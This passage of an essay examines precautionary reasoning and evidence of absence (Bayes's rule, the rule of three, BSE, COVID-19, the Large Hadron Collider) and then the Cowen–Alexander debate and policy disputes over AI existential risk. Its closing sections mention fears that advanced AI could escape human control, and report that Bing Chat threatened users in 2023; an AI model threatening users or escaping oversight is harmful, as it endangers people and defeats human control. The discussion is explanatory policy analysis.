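The comparison with the accident is misleading because the shutdown could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. It was meant to prevent future accidents, so the deaths it caused should be compared with the deaths those accidents would probably have caused. In terms of the rule, Neidell and colleagues measured part of *C*, but not *p* or *L*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown causes 300 deaths a year and a serious accident would kill 3,000 people. The shutdown would then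 save lives overall only if the annual chance of such an accident were above 10 per cent. If an accident would kill 300,000, the threshold would be 0.1 per cent.

Besides the deaths from higher prices, the shutdown's harms would also include air pollution from burning more fossil fuel. But a heating subsidy might have prevented some of those deaths without restarting any reactors, so they don't all count against the shutdown itself.

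Despite these limits, the study is a useful corrective to the review of false alarms. Nuclear accidents happen, so the Japanese shutdown would not be a false alarm under Hansen and Tickner's definition, however many people died of cold. A regulator who counted only false alarms and missed warnings would overlook those deaths.

### What the record can show about the burden of proof

A good record could help decide which side should bear the burden of proof for a familiar kind of product. Suppose 100 new food additives arouse some suspicion. Making a company test one before selling it costs 2, and each harmful additive that reaches the market causes a loss of 50. If ten of the 100 are harmful, testing them all costs 200 and prevents a loss of 500, so it makes sense to put the burden on the companies. If only two are harmful, testing still costs 200 but prevents a loss of only 100. The break-even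 share is 2/50, or 4 per cent, which is the *C*/*L* rule applied to a whole class of products.

To estimate the share, a researcher would have to follow every suspected additive from the first warning, including those that turned out to be harmless and those that regulators ignored. The European Environment Agency's histories began with disasters, and the review of false alarms began with complaints about overreaction, so even combining the two would not produce a representative sample.

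Aiming for a record without false alarms would also be a mistake. If a precaution costs 1 and the loss would be 1,000, a regulator following the rule will act on some dangers that are only 1 per cent likely, and 99 out of 100 of these will not be real. When a missed warning would be much worse than a false alarm, a regulator who almost never raises a false alarm is probably acting too late.

Past cases give much less guidance about unprecedented dangers. Records of sweeteners and food preservatives can help estimate the danger of another sweetener, but there is no good reason to expect the same share of warnings to be right about a technology that works very differently. The next loss could also be larger than any on record. No one would be alive to read a record of human extinction, so people can infer little from its absence.

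A short record can be misleading even about a familiar danger. In 1976, some flu experts theorized that major epidemics came every eleven years, because there had been epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968. This made an epidemic in 1977 seem plausible, although the next one in that pattern would have come in 1979. The swine flu epidemic they feared never came. When a danger has no past cases, an estimate of *p* has to come from theory, analogy and tests of the technology itself.

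## When finding no danger is evidence of safety

Most of the disagreements so far have been about rules, such as who must supply evidence and who bears the consequences of mistakes, but once somebody has looked for a danger and found nothing, people also disagree about how likely the danger still is. Supporters of the demonstrated-danger view tend to treat a clean result as permission to carry on, while supporters of strong precaution ask whether the test was good enough to rely on. Anyone who weighs the two mistakes needs a new estimate of *p*. All of them need to know whether the search would have found the danger if it were there, and Walton's good arguments from ignorance rely on the premise that it would have. Probability theory shows how much this affects the estimate of *p*.

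### How much a failed search lowers the probability

The power of a search is the probability that it would find a danger if one existed. Its false-positive rate is the probability that it would raise an alarm about something harmless. Suppose a regulator thinks a new additive has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, because about one in ten similar additives turned out to be. Researchers test it with a method that has a 5 per cent false-positive rate and find no danger.

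To see what the regulator should now think, imagine 1,000 such additives, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are not:

| | Test with 95% power | Test with 10% power |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful additives that pass | 5 | 90 |
| Harmless additives that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that an additive that passed is harmful | 5 in 860, about 0.6% | 90 in 945, about 9.5% |

Finding no harm in the powerful test reduces the probability of danger to about a seventeenth of what it was, while finding none in the weak test hardly changes it. In both cases, the company can truthfully announce that researchers found no evidence of harm.

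The calculation is an application of Bayes's rule, a theorem about how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. If *h* is the starting probability of harm, *w* the power and *f* the false-positive rate, then the probability of harm after a clean result is

*h*(1 − *w*) / [*h*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)].

A clean result multiplies the odds of harm by (1 − *w*)/(1 − *f*), which is 1/19 for the powerful test and 18/19 for the weak one. If the power is no higher than the false-positive rate, the odds don't fall, because harmful additives pass at least as often as harmless ones.

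The starting probability matters too. If the regulator had initially put the chance of harm at 50 per cent, the powerful test would have left it at 5 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. Two people who agree about a trial can therefore still disagree about whether the additive is safe. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, use both factors to explain why "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a bad argument. No test would detect ghosts reliably, and few people thought ghosts likely to begin with.

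Even a powerful test doesn't always settle what to do. If a precaution costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent, a 0.6 per cent probability of danger is still above the 0.1 per cent threshold for taking it. A second independent test with the same power that also found no danger would lower the probability to about 0.03 per cent, and the regulator could then drop the precaution.

#### Absence of evidence

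A failed search can be evidence that the thing sought doesn't exist. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that this is true under fairly weak conditions. The searcher must not already be certain, the evidence must be more likely to turn up if the thing exists than if it doesn't, and the searcher must take account of everything else they know. Under these conditions, the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false. People often use it to dismiss failed searches, as Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, did in 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

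In Stephens's example, if there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, that is evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, their absence is no longer evidence of anything. The Ethyl Corporation could have hidden signs of danger in the same way once it obtained the right to approve the Bureau of Mines' manuscripts on leaded petrol. A reader who knew about the arrangement should have treated a reassuring report as much weaker evidence of safety.

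The motto does hold if nobody has searched. Somebody who never looks for tracks won't see any, whether or not a bear came, so seeing none doesn't make a bear less likely. The same is true of a drug whose side effects nobody has studied. Stephens adds that the proof shows only which way a failed search should move people's beliefs, and that other evidence might still outweigh the failed search.

Bayes's rule also limits what people on either side can consistently say after a test. Before the powerful test, the regulator should expect an alarm 14 per cent of the time, and an alarm would raise the probability of harm from 10 to about 68 per cent. The probabilities of harm after an alarm and after a clean result, weighted by how likely each result is, average exactly 10 per cent. So a critic who would have taken an alarm as strong evidence of harm can't call a clean result worthless, and a company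 shouldn't advertise a clean result if it would have dismissed an alarm as meaningless.

#### Many weak searches

Weak searches can add up, but it takes about 55 independent tests with 10 per cent power, all finding no harm, to lower the odds of harm as much as one such test with 95 per cent power. If all 55 have the same blind spot, they are not independent, and the last 54 may add almost nothing. Studies that compared one group of lead-exposed Americans with another had such a blind spot, and doing more of them could not remove it.

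A regulator may also be unsure whether a test works. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the powerful test is useless for this additive, perhaps because the harm occurs in people but not in rats. A clean result then leaves a 1.6 per cent chance of harm, almost three times as high as if the test were known to work. Repeating the same test can never lower that chance below about 1.1 per cent, because the doubt about whether rats are the right animals remains. A different kind of test could lower it further.

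### What a clean record can hide

Power is not one fixed number for each study, because a common harm is easier to find than a rare one. Suppose 3,000 people take a drug in a trial, and the harm in question is one that doctors would certainly recognise, such as sudden liver failure in healthy volunteers. The chance that at least one person suffers it depends on its true rate:

| True rate of liver failure | Chance of at least one case among 3,000 people |
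|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% |

If the trial finds no cases, that is strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. If there is no harm in *n* independent cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is the rate at which *n* cases would all pass without harm only 5 per cent of the time. If the rate is *r*, the chance of no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an *r* of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

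So a trial of 3,000 people that finds no liver failure is compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, 1,000 of them could suffer liver failure. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000, the company would need to test about 30,000 people.

The limit of 3/*n* means only that a higher rate would rarely have produced such a clean record. It is not an estimate of the rate, which may well be zero. Nor does it mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is lower, since that would depend on how likely each rate was beforehand.

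The rule also assumes that the searchers would have noticed every case. If doctors recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If the harm is a common illness such as a heart attack, some people in the trial will have one even without the drug, so researchers need to compare how often it occurs in people who took the drug and in similar people who didn't.

The 24 successful shuttle flights that Lawrence Mulloy cited to the Rogers commission were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the rule of three, they were compatible with a disaster on about one flight in eight. None of them had launched with O-rings as cold as Challenger's, which made the evidence weaker still.

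A search for harm can be too short as well as too small. A trial that lasts six months has almost no power to find a cancer that takes 20 years to develop, even if it includes a million people. Specialists in some fields have worked out how long to wait. Andone and Lomelí Hernández describe how, after cancer treatment, doctors repeat the scans, blood tests or biopsies that suit the type of cancer, and discharge the patient only if nothing turns up for a set period. The doctors know they may have missed a tumour, but they also know from experience how long tumours take to return, whereas nobody has such experience of a new disease.

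### How people judge these arguments

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people reason in roughly this way. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) ran an experiment in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, which Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) summarise in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* People read short dialogues, including some in which one character tried to persuade another that a drug did or did not have side effects. The experimenters varied whether there was one study or 50, and whether the listener already leaned towards the conclusion. As Bayes's rule predicts, people found 50 studies more convincing than one, and they thought a listener who was already inclined to agree should end up more convinced.

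They also found "the drug is toxic, because a test showed toxic effects" more convincing than "the drug is not toxic, because a test showed none". This preference is right for many tests. Suppose a drug is as likely to be toxic as not, and a test detects 80 per cent of toxic drugs but wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. After a positive result, the drug is about 94 per cent likely to be toxic. After a negative result, it is only about 83 per cent likely to be harmless. But if the drug had a 10 per cent chance of being toxic before the test, it would be 64 per cent likely to be toxic after a positive result and about 98 per cent likely to be harmless after a negative one, mainly because it was already 90 per cent likely to be harmless.

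Hahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University, using new topics including cloning and the privatisation of public transport. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Arguments from positive evidence averaged 4.53, and arguments from negative evidence 4.27. The source of the evidence mattered far more. Arguments from a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, while those from an unreliable one, such as a television interview with passers-by, averaged 3.21.

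Another of their experiments, with 72 undergraduates, tested a stranger form of the argument, in which people infer that something is so because nobody has said that it isn't. For example, suppose the organiser of a staff picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. This is weak evidence that he is coming if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but much stronger evidence if everybody has. Similarly, participants were fairly willing to conclude that a book was on the library shelf because the catalogue didn't list it as missing. This argument scored 6.16 out of 10, compared with 4.0 for the ordinary negative argument about the book. Across all four topics, however, the stranger form averaged only 3.36.

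Logicians call the assumption behind this *epistemic closure*, meaning that everything there is to know is already in the record. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* describes a version in computer logic, where a program treats a statement as false if it can't prove it. This works for a train timetable, which lists every stop, but would work poorly for a database of chemical hazards that covers a small fraction of chemicals.

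These experiments show that people's judgements move in the right direction. They show less clearly whether the judgements move far enough, because the dialogues didn't give the power of any test, so there was no correct number to compare the ratings with. *Rational argument, rational inference* defends testing such broad patterns as a reasonable first step, and describes later attempts to fit a numerical model to the ratings.

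#### Cummings's study of 879 people

A larger study, *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health* (Cummings, 2015), used scenarios much closer to real public health decisions. The 879 participants were aged 18 to 65 and came from a range of educational, social and ethnic backgrounds. They filled in an anonymous questionnaire with eight short passages, each including a claim that there was no evidence of something. They answered questions such as "Is the new drug safe for use in human subjects?" with yes, no or don't know, and explained why. Two further questions tested reading comprehension, partly to disguise the purpose of the study.

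Cummings varied whether researchers had had time to gather the relevant evidence (closure) and whether somebody had searched it thoroughly. In one scenario, for example, several thousand people had taken part in trials of a new asthma drug, and an expert committee had studied all the results. In another, there was an extensive literature on a food additive, but the scientist who vouched for the additive hadn't read much of it. Half of the scenarios were real and half were invented.

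| | Accepted the conclusion, invented scenario | Accepted the conclusion, real scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Full evidence, thorough search | 68.4% (asthma drug) | 71.4% (scrapie, a sheep disease) |
| Full evidence, limited search | 33% (dairy additive) | 17.6% (genetically modified foods) |
| Incomplete evidence, thorough search | 16.6% (source of food poisoning) | 25.3% (swine flu vaccine) |
| Incomplete evidence, limited search | 10.3% (factory effluent) | 20% (BSE, or "mad cow disease") |

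Most people accepted the conclusion when both conditions held, and most rejected it when either failed. Many gave good reasons. One man compared BSE with asbestosis, which can appear 30 years after someone breathes in asbestos, and asked how anyone could know the incubation period of a human version of a disease that had just emerged. A single weakness seemed to make people stricter about everything else. Some who read that regulators around the world had reviewed the swine flu vaccine trials at length still wanted a bigger review.

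Cummings suggests that people may have found the double negative in "no evidence that it is unsafe" difficult, which would have lowered acceptance. But each combination had only two scenarios, so other differences between the passages could explain some of the gaps. People may have rejected the claim about modified foods because they already distrusted such foods, and they knew how the BSE crisis had turned out. The ranking also differs slightly in the real scenarios, where slightly more people accepted the claim about BSE than the one about modified foods. Since acceptances and rejections add up to 100 per cent, the rejections presumably include people who answered "don't know".

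### BSE and the disease that hadn't had time to appear

The participants had an advantage over the British public of the early 1990s, because the passages described what researchers had and hadn't done. People who heard a minister or a medical officer on the news usually got only the conclusion.

BSE, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy, is a fatal brain disease that emerged in British cattle in November 1986. People worried that eating infected beef might cause something like Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal human brain disease. In May 1990, after a domestic cat had died of a similar illness, the government's expert committee on these diseases held an emergency meeting. The committee wrote to the Chief Medical Officer, saying that any risk from eating beef was "minute" and that everyone could eat it. In January 1994, the next Chief Medical Officer, Kenneth Calman, said there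 was "no evidence whatever" that BSE caused CJD. In March 1996, the government announced that the disease had probably spread to humans. The human form has since killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

The statements about evidence were true when officials made them. But these diseases can take years or decades to show symptoms, so a search for human cases in 1990 was unlikely to find any even if BSE could infect people. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that it could and, if so, a 5 per cent chance of seeing a recognisable case by then. Finding none would have lowered the first probability only to about 9.5 per cent. Calman's "whatever" made the search sound more thorough, but looking harder would not have made symptoms appear sooner.

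The committee had a better argument than the lack of human cases, based on an analogy with scrapie. A 15-year study of CJD in France and a review of worldwide research had found no sign that scrapie passed from sheep to people. Cummings considers it reasonable to conclude from this that scrapie doesn't infect people, since researchers had had plenty of time and had searched well. Officials then reasoned that BSE resembled scrapie and so wouldn't infect people either. This second step was the weak one, because the evidence about scrapie was reassuring about BSE only to the extent that the two diseases were alike. The sick cat was a reason to doubt that they were, because nobody had recorded such a disease in a domestic cat before.

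Lord Phillips's public inquiry into the BSE crisis, which reported in 2000, found that officials had met each public concern with "the same refrains": there was no evidence BSE could pass to humans, and beef was safe to eat. It judged their communication about risk flawed but did not accuse the government of lying. Ministers and officials had believed the risk was remote and were afraid of causing a panic.

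In 1989 the government banned the use in human food of the cattle organs most likely to carry the infection, which was a sensible precaution against an unproven danger. But it told people that beef was safe, when it should have said that it would take many years to find out. Calman came closer to saying this in October 1995, when he said that the long incubation period of CJD made it important to keep watching for cases, but he still said in the same statement that beef was safe.

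On 14 January 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence" that the new coronavirus in Wuhan passed from person to person. Investigators had known about the outbreak for only about two weeks and had concentrated on patients with links to one seafood market, so they could easily miss people who had caught the virus from somebody else. There were also good reasons to suspect transmission, since the related viruses behind SARS and MERS both spread between people. If the probability of such transmission was 50 per cent before the search, and the search had a 10 per cent chance of detecting it if it was occurring, finding nothing would have lowered the probability only to about 47 per cent. WHO expert Maria Van Kerkhove said the same day that limited transmission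 was possible, particularly within families. Six days later Zhong Nanshan, an expert for the Chinese government, confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Physicists had a far better search for danger to rely on in the case of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Before it started up in 2008, critics feared that its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Nobody could test these fears by running the machine cautiously and waiting to see what happened.

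CERN's safety group argued that collisions like those in the Large Hadron Collider had already happened many times in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Earth all the time, and some of the collisions are more energetic than any in the collider. The group estimated in 2008 that over the planet's history such collisions had been equivalent to running the collider's whole research programme about 100,000 times. The Earth still exists, as do the Moon, the Sun and the other stars, which cosmic rays have also been hitting for billions of years.

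By the rule of three, 100,000 programmes without a disaster would allow a risk of up to 3 in 100,000 for the next one. That wouldn't be very comforting when the whole planet is at stake, but counting the Sun and other stars makes the limit vastly smaller. A slow effect would also have had billions of years to appear, unlike in the search for human BSE.

#### Two objections to the cosmic-ray argument

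One objection is that a cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost standing still, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth. In the collider, two beams meet head on, and something they produce could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. If so, the Earth's survival would be weak evidence that slow black holes are harmless.

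The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this in 2008 by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even fast-moving black holes. If such black holes could form and could destroy the Earth in less than billions of years, they should have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. This search avoided the low power that the earlier one might have had.

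The other objection is that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see an intact Earth however often such disasters happened elsewhere. The survival of the Moon or a distant white dwarf largely avoids this problem, except for a disaster that would spread at close to the speed of light and leave no observers. In a 2005 paper, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the Earth's age to address this case. If such disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed rather late. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that these disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

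#### The chance that the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a more general difficulty in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). As with the one-in-a-billion estimate for cancer, a tiny calculated risk is reassuring only if the calculation is reliable, and the experts' argument might rest on a mistaken theory, an unsuitable model or a slip in the arithmetic. If *X* is the disaster and *A* is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability people should care about is

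P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument were flawed. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the overall risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. With the world's population at about 6.7 billion in 2008, the expected number of deaths would be about 6,700 instead of about seven.

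Experts do make such mistakes. The three philosophers use the retraction rate of journal papers as a rough guide to how often scientific arguments fail. They also describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which released about 15 megatons, at least twice what its designers had predicted. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

The same formula shows why it was wrong to call the risk from BSE "minute". Suppose the committee had been 90 per cent sure that BSE would behave like scrapie, and thought there was a one-in-three chance of human infection if it didn't. The overall risk would have been more than 3 per cent, no matter how good the evidence about scrapie was.

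A defender of the collider can fairly ask where the second 1 in 1,000 comes from. A flaw in the safety argument only removes one reason for thinking the machine safe, and people then have to rely on whatever else they know. If the chance of disaster would still be one in a billion with the argument flawed, the overall risk stays at one in a billion. Nobody knows how to measure the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and depending on the value chosen, the formula can give a risk a thousand times higher than the calculated one or no higher.

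The formula does not count against every activity, either. The argument that a new sandwich is safe might be flawed, but even then nobody would have reason to think the sandwich could destroy the world, so the second part of the sum stays negligible.

A flawed argument could overstate or understate a risk, but these possible errors don't cancel out. If the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower, but it can be much higher.

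A better defence is that the physicists had several arguments. Theory predicts that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once, and the evidence from white dwarfs doesn't depend on that prediction. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is still 1 in 1,000, possible flaws add only one in a billion to the risk. The true figure would be higher, because the arguments rely on some of the same theories and so overlap somewhat. The paper's most useful lesson for anyone with a tiny risk estimate is still that making the calculation more precise hardly helps once the chance of a flaw is larger than the risk, but a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions can help a lot.

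The collider has run for years without destroying the Earth. This is almost no evidence against Ord and his colleagues' argument, because we would almost certainly have seen the same outcome if the risk were one in a million.

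## How the argument runs over advanced AI

Physicists could show that collisions like those in the Large Hadron Collider had already happened many times in nature, but there is no natural precedent for an artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than its makers. Some researchers fear that such a system could escape human control and kill everyone, which they call an existential risk. Others think this is speculation. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued over what to conclude if nobody knows whether such a system would be dangerous.

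### Cowen's radical agnosticism

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had any real idea what they would change. People can imperfectly predict a radical technology's short-term effects, but they are bad at predicting its long-term ones. Cowen concludes that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is unlikely and extinction is one of many distant possibilities.

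He also explains why so many people talk themselves into worrying. Destroying is easier than creating, and it is also easier to describe. Someone who tries to work out the future from scratch will struggle to describe how a changed economy, new laws and new habits might fit together, but can describe the end of the world in a sentence. So the longer they think about it, the gloomier they get, whether or not the danger is real.

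This is the best part of Cowen's case for agnosticism. If people can invent a vivid disaster story about a harmless technology almost as easily as about a dangerous one, hearing such a story should barely raise anyone's estimate of the danger. But it shouldn't lower the estimate either. Cowen has given a reason to ignore the stories, but that reason doesn't settle how dangerous the technology is.

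Some arguments for worrying about advanced AI don't depend on predictions about the distant future. An engineer can warn that a reactor design is prone to meltdown without foreseeing how nuclear power will change society. Similarly, a researcher might argue that developers don't know how to make a very capable system do what they intend. That claim could be wrong, but the history of the printing press has little bearing on whether it is.

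Cowen expects readers to ask whether they would board a plane if they were radically uncertain that it could land. He replies that nobody can stay on the ground. Americans have spent most of their lives in a dominant country, without radical technological change, and he thinks this period is ending anyway. In his view, the choice is therefore whether the upheaval comes with the benefits of AI. He thinks those benefits could be immense and include help against other existential risks. He also thinks waiting would let China catch up, because he sees no prospect of international cooperation. He still supports work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

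The reply about the plane compares the available options, as supporters of the weighing view recommend, and it is stronger than the appeal to ignorance. But it is in tension with that appeal, because Cowen's expectation that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad is a long-range forecast about a radical technology. He also leaves out the option of going ahead more slowly or with more testing.

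Cowen puts the burden of proof on those who worry about AI risk. According to the episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that they need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander (2023) accused Cowen, whose blog is Marginal Revolution (MR), of reasoning that nobody has any idea how AI will go and "therefore, it'll be fine". Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 per cent, so he thought survival more likely, but he objected to the inference. He said he would still object even if AI turned out to be the best thing that ever happened.

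Alexander had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three possibilities.

**Extinction has a low base rate.** Some people argue that things that might kill humanity almost never do, so we should assume that AI won't unless we have a strong argument that it will. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody has recorded such a visit, but it would be strange to conclude that the ship is nothing to worry about. For AI, the base rate depends on which events people count. It is about 0 per cent if they count a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and about 100 per cent if they count the dozen or so occasions when a more intelligent human-like species replaced its predecessor.

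Both counts are weak evidence. Some of those early species may have evolved into their successors instead of being wiped out by them. And even if AI were just another invention, a sample of only a hundred harmless inventions is compatible with a risk of up to 3 per cent for the next one, by the rule of three.

**Extinction is only one possibility among many.** If people die in one of 100 possible futures, the chance of extinction is 1 per cent only if every future is equally likely. In Alexander's starship example, the aliens might want to share their technology, study humans, buy uranium, convert people to their religion or settle on Venus, or they might all be long dead. Anyone can keep adding harmless outcomes to such a list and make the danger look as small as they like. The outcomes also differ in how specific they are. "The aliens want to study us" includes far more possibilities than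 his story about a religion that requires them to give gingerbread biscuits to one civilisation every 555 galactic years.

The same confusion affects Cowen's claim that every specific scenario is unlikely. Suppose there are 200 scenarios, each with a probability of 0.5 per cent, and humanity dies out in 66 of them. Each scenario is very unlikely, but the chance of extinction is 33 per cent, the same as Alexander's estimate. To show that extinction is unlikely, Cowen would have to show that the scenarios that include it have a low total probability.

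**Nobody has proved the danger, so its probability is zero.** This is an argument from ignorance, and Alexander compares it with the early reassurances about the coronavirus. He thinks people who can't prove something either way have to make a best guess. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, it probably doesn't, because most things don't cure cancer. That guess relies on what people know about other drugs, and they have no comparable knowledge about the starship.

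Cowen allows that AI could cause human extinction, but calls it a "distant possibility". Alexander complains that the phrase could mean 1 per cent or 33 per cent, and that it sounds both modest and reassuring only because Cowen doesn't give a number. The complaint is fair, since even a 1 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a great deal of precaution.

### Does ignorance mean 50 per cent?

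Alexander ends by proposing that someone who has no idea whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" should give the statement a probability of 50 per cent. He argues that anyone with a different estimate must be relying on something besides ignorance and should make a specific case for it.

Equal chances are sensible for the nonsense question, because the listener knows nothing about either word and so has no reason to favour "bloxors are greeblic" over "bloxors are not greeblic". But this is still a way of counting scenarios, with only two on the list. Suppose the listener learns that every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, mumbly or trask. Applying the rule to each statement separately would give each 50 per cent, for an impossible total of 150. Counting three possibilities gives each a third. If the listener then learns that trask bloxors come in two kinds, counting four possibilities gives "greeblic"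 only a quarter.

Advanced AI might kill everyone, leave people alive but powerless, or leave them better off. At most one of these can be the final outcome, so they can't all have a probability of 50 per cent. Anyone who picks one outcome and compares it with "anything else" has determined the answer by how they divided the possibilities. Alexander rightly objected to this trick in the case of the starship.

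Alexander could reply that his rule applies only to total ignorance, and that people know too much about AI for it to apply. That would defend the rule but make it almost useless, since people rarely care about statements they don't understand at all. He doesn't use the rule for AI himself. He says he reached 33 per cent after thinking about the question a lot.

He can answer Cowen without the rule by pointing out that ignorance alone doesn't justify a low estimate. It doesn't justify a high one either, so an estimate of 33 per cent needs supporting reasons as much as one near zero does.

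### Evidence before regulation

The dispute became practical in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate developers of the most powerful AI models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes some of the bill's opponents. Members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

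*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) makes a more careful demand for evidence. It says that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard", because a major law written without understanding the risk could do more harm than good. It calls for researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. Restricting a chatbot may achieve little if it only repeats instructions that anyone can find online.

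The 17 researchers recommended acting before a disaster happens. They asked for more transparency from developers, possibly including a registry of capable models, and for tests and monitoring that would give early warning. They also wanted a blueprint for how governments might respond to particular capabilities or harms. But they didn't define "highly committal" or "high" in their principle, so people who accept it can still disagree about almost any bill.

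#### Doubts about the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates like Alexander's. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways in which a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic:

- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from records of similar drivers. Nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI.
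- **A reliable theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI and its governance will develop.
- **A good track record.** Someone who predicts elections well has shown no skill at predicting extinction.

They say that without any of these, a probability is only a guess. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12 per cent or more. The median for forecasters with strong track records was 0.38 per cent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

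Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster can have a good overall record and still habitually exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ on only one event in 100, so their scores barely differ. By one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably who was better. They conclude that nobody can detect such exaggeration.

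This goes too far, because a tester could ask forecasters only about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be only about 5 per cent. The real obstacle for AI is the lack of past cases, since there aren't 300 comparable extinction risks to test anyone on.

The wide range of estimates matters more for some policies than for others. If a precaution would be worth taking even at a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction, both medians in the tournament are high enough to justify it. If it would be worth taking only at 2 per cent or more, the AI experts' median justifies it and the other forecasters' median does not. Narayanan and Kapoor put little trust in any of the figures, but their advice is consistent with this reasoning. They want governments to choose policies that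 suit a wide range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

They are less cautious when they forecast that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a claim they promise to argue for later. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if the future is so hard to predict. If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to see how anyone can know whether a restriction would raise or lower it.

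Their other argument doesn't depend on prediction. They say governments need to justify restrictions on people's freedom and should not base them on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric" and falls on those who want the restrictions. This is a more political form of More's argument about the freedom to innovate, and it has the same gap, because people who object to bearing the danger also have a claim on the government.

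#### How a high standard can keep evidence away

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence but argue that requiring strong evidence before acting can stop governments from getting it. AI companies hold much of the relevant information. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's new Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn from the incident.

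Companies may also have reasons not to record the dangers they find, just as the makers of leaded petrol had a reason not to look for harm. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help somebody sue the company. If regulators can act only on existing evidence, they reward companies for leaving dangers unrecorded.

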